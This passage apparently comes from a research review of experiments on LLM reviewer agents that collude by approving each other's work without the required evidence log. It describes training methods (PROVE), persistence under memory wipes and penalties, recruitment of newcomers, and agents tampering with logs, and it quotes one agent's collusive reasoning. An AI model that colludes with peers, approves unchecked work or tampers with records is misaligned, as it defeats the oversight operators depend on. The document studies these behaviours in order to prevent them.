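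The other calls to the model also receive rewards. A message gets the average reward of the two agents' verdicts, because it affects what both agents can check. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Each step an agent takes to solve its own task gets +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Some training runs allowed messages long enough to hold the log. Otherwise, a model could have earned the best possible verdict reward by rejecting everything. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report a similar danger when training single agents. When they used only a penalty for forbidden actions, task success fell to zero in every run because the agents learned to do nothing. Combining the penalty with a reward for success worked much better. On one set of computer tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode without a clear change in success, although the small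 model they used rarely succeeded anyway.

### What the training changed

Luo, Fu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each. The agents saw the same misleading feedback as before, and only the signal used to update the weights changed. The table shows results on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| | Before training | After training |
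|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Runs in which collusion lasted | 100% | 0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved, in all runs | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Where the log could fit: verdicts that accept without it | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Where the log could fit: verdicts that accept correct work with it | 40.5% | 50.5% |

The drop in collusion is far too large to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the change in task success runs from −5.2 to +4.0 percentage points, so a small loss is possible. These intervals describe only variation among the ten test sequences, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ from the first.

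When the complete log arrived, the model accepted 92.3 per cent of the time, about the same as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. Some of the remaining acceptances that the program counted as made without the log are less serious than they look. Of those made when the log could fit, 36.4 per cent followed a complete log in a format that the program didn't recognise.

However, when the log couldn't fit, following the rule reduced the share of correct verdicts from about 65 to 18 per cent, because the trained agents rejected so much good work. This drop in accuracy comes from the rule, and training can't remove it.

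Agents solved more of their own tasks and colluded less when training also rewarded them for those tasks. After four rounds of training without this reward, they solved 80.8 per cent of their tasks and colluded in 25 per cent of episodes. With it, they solved 86.7 per cent and colluded in 8.3 per cent. Luo, Fu and colleagues suggest that training only the reviewing role also changes how the model does its own tasks, because it uses the same weights for both.

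The trained behaviour carried over to small changes in the task. Training cut collusion from 51.7 per cent to zero with a reworded rule, from 40 per cent to zero with a 100-character message limit, and from 51.7 to 1.7 per cent with a 400-character limit. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. Training one of two reviewers may therefore be enough to prevent mutual acceptance, though not to stop the untrained one from accepting unchecked work.

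All of these tests used the same environment, and the rule always concerned the same kind of evidence. The method needs a check that the agents can't influence, such as a program that confirms tests have passed. It doesn't cover rules that require discretion to judge the evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, according to METR, so an operator would also have to protect the record the reward depends on.

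### What happens to a pair that already colludes

Cahyono studied agents that had already begun to collude, using a version of the same task with only code analysis and two rounds of messages. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs after their second mutual acceptance, then resumed the same histories under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

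| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
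| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was needed to start collusion, since pairs that had never received one never colluded, but it was not needed to keep collusion going. One DeepSeek agent, which seems to have mistaken its own habit for the protocol, reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

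Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted without the log, so mutual acceptance ended. But the remaining colluder still accepted without the log in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. An operator who counted only mutual acceptances would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

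Erasing only part of both agents' memories often failed to stop collusion. Without their past chat, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45 per cent of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in all of them. Removing the private notes had little effect on any model, although agents usually wrote such notes before the first acceptance. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, collusion also faded once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory.

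Wiping memory worked here because the agents had nowhere else to keep a record. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that pass misaligned goals to later agents through stored memory. Removing the memory cut this from 71 to 11 per cent but didn't end it, because agents passed goals on through files instead. An agent that can write files or post to a shared board may need a much wider reset.

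These persistence rates are probably overestimates, since the study included only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. They also depend on the task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on data-search tasks, collusion continued in only one of 25 episodes after the end of the reward was announced.

### Why the penalty failed

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. Suppose both agents' work is correct, as it usually is. If both accept without the log, the penalty reduces each agent's score from 20 points to 10. If only one agent switches to rejecting, it avoids the penalty but gives a wrong verdict, so it also earns 10. If both reject, they earn nothing. An agent looking back at its record would see that colluding still earned it more points than the early episodes in which both had rejected.

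The average payoffs, with partners who are right 87 per cent of the time, show the same problem.

| | Average points for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both accept, no penalty | 17.4 |
| Both accept, with the penalty | 7.4 |
| Both reject | 2.6 |

If only one agent switched, its average would rise from 7.4 to 10, but it would gain only in episodes where its partner's work is wrong. Cahyono ran the penalty for four episodes, so at this error rate an agent would have a 57 per cent chance of never encountering wrong work. The penalty would have to exceed 14.8 points for mutual rejection to be better for the pair than mutual acceptance.

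Money can't be the whole explanation, because most pairs kept colluding when there was no reward. The agents also didn't know what the unexplained penalty was for. When an audit message named the violation, the same penalty cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19 per cent, and collusion fell in all 15 histories. The message had much less effect on the other two models. The study may also have been too small to detect the effect of the unexplained penalty on GPT-6-Luna, whose rate fell from 83 to 66 per cent, a drop that would matter if it were real.

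Penalties can reduce collusion between language agents in other settings. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that charging two sellers expected damages brought their prices close to the competitive level, while a warning in the prompt only partly worked.

Repairing the channel had a clearer effect. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Its partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. The repair probably had this effect because an agent could now earn points by reading the log and giving a correct verdict, so the rule and the reward no longer conflicted.

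But this test measured whether agents accepted faulty work, not whether they accepted work without its log. In another pilot, GPT-6-Luna colluders rejected wrong work in 25 of 27 cases without any repair, after the partner admitted its answer might be wrong. Colluders may therefore reject obvious faults and still approve unchecked work that looks fine. The untrained agents in the PROVE experiment accepted work without the complete log in 47.5 per cent of verdicts, even when the log could fit. A better test of the repair would let an agent send only a summary when it could have sent the log, and check whether its partner accepts the work.

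### Who to penalise in a larger group

With two agents, each verdict has one reviewer, so it is easy to penalise the agent responsible. Suppose three agents vote on a piece of work and two approve it without evidence. If training gives all three a reward of −1, the honest agent gets the same reward whichever way it votes, so it learns nothing from voting correctly. PROVE avoids this by rewarding each verdict separately, but a message read by many agents could influence many verdicts, and its sender may deserve little of the credit or blame for them.

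Larger groups can also break the rule without any two agents accepting each other's work. Agent A could approve B's work without checking it, B could do the same for C, and C for A. A count of mutual acceptances would be zero, but PROVE's reward would still penalise all three verdicts.

Rewarding evidence may not stop a coalition that follows the evidence rule. If each of three agents has time to read only one log, A and B could always read each other's and reject C's work for lack of evidence. Every verdict would follow the rule, but C would never get its work approved. The two-agent task can't test for this because it has no outsider.

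### Whether a remaining colluder recruits others

When one agent was replaced and the reward continued, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the replacement was a different model.

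This isn't necessarily recruitment, because a pair with a colluder needs only one more agent to start accepting, while a new pair needs both. Newcomers accepted 40 per cent of the time beside a GPT-6-Luna colluder and 31 per cent in a new pair, a difference that wasn't significant. For DeepSeek, the rate was 79 per cent in both cases. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often beside a colluder, at 49 per cent compared with 22 per cent. Newcomers from the other two models seem to have learned mostly from the reward.

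Newcomers also influenced colluders. After the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders accepted less often with a newcomer that followed the rule than with their old partner. In a larger group, the outcome might depend on which side has more members. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice of word ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. Those agents had no rule to break, so the figures are only a rough guide. An experimenter could test whether the majority matters by placing one colluder among four new agents, and then one new agent among four colluders, with and without the reward.

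### Less collusion, or fewer signs of it?

If a penalty depends on what a monitor reads in the agents' messages, training could teach the agents to write more carefully while they keep colluding. PROVE's reward depends on the verdict and on whether the log arrived, so agents can't earn it through wording alone. The fall in unverified acceptances is therefore a real change in behaviour in this task.

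The private notes are harder to interpret. Among notes written after agents learned that a rejection had been wrong, the share that relaxed the rule fell from 78 to 32 per cent. Each note received the same reward as the next verdict, so training may have changed how agents reasoned or only what they wrote. The notes were still of some use, because one trained agent wrote before the only remaining collusive episode that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". In a related case, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded models' private reasoning during some of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which includes evidence that the grading had not made the reasoning harder to monitor.

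Agents that perform equally well after training can also have learned different things. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes one pricing agent trained against a rival that copied its last price and another trained against a rival that cheated. When paired with copies of themselves, both earned the same profits, but only the agent trained against the cheater punished price cuts. Likewise, two models with equally low collusion rates might behave very differently when a partner offers a deal or threatens to retaliate.

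Further training could bring collusion back after agents have been trained to stop. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to misbehave, trained them to stop, and then trained them again on either other data or the original bad examples. Training on good examples often suppressed the misbehaviour only superficially. Making the model continue from partly written bad answers and rewarding it for recovering suppressed the misbehaviour more durably in most settings.

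Luo, Fu and colleagues did not report what happens to their trained model after further training. They also started every run with an empty memory, so the trained agents rarely had a long record of collusion to overcome. An experimenter could give the trained agents Cahyono's saved histories and see whether they stop colluding.
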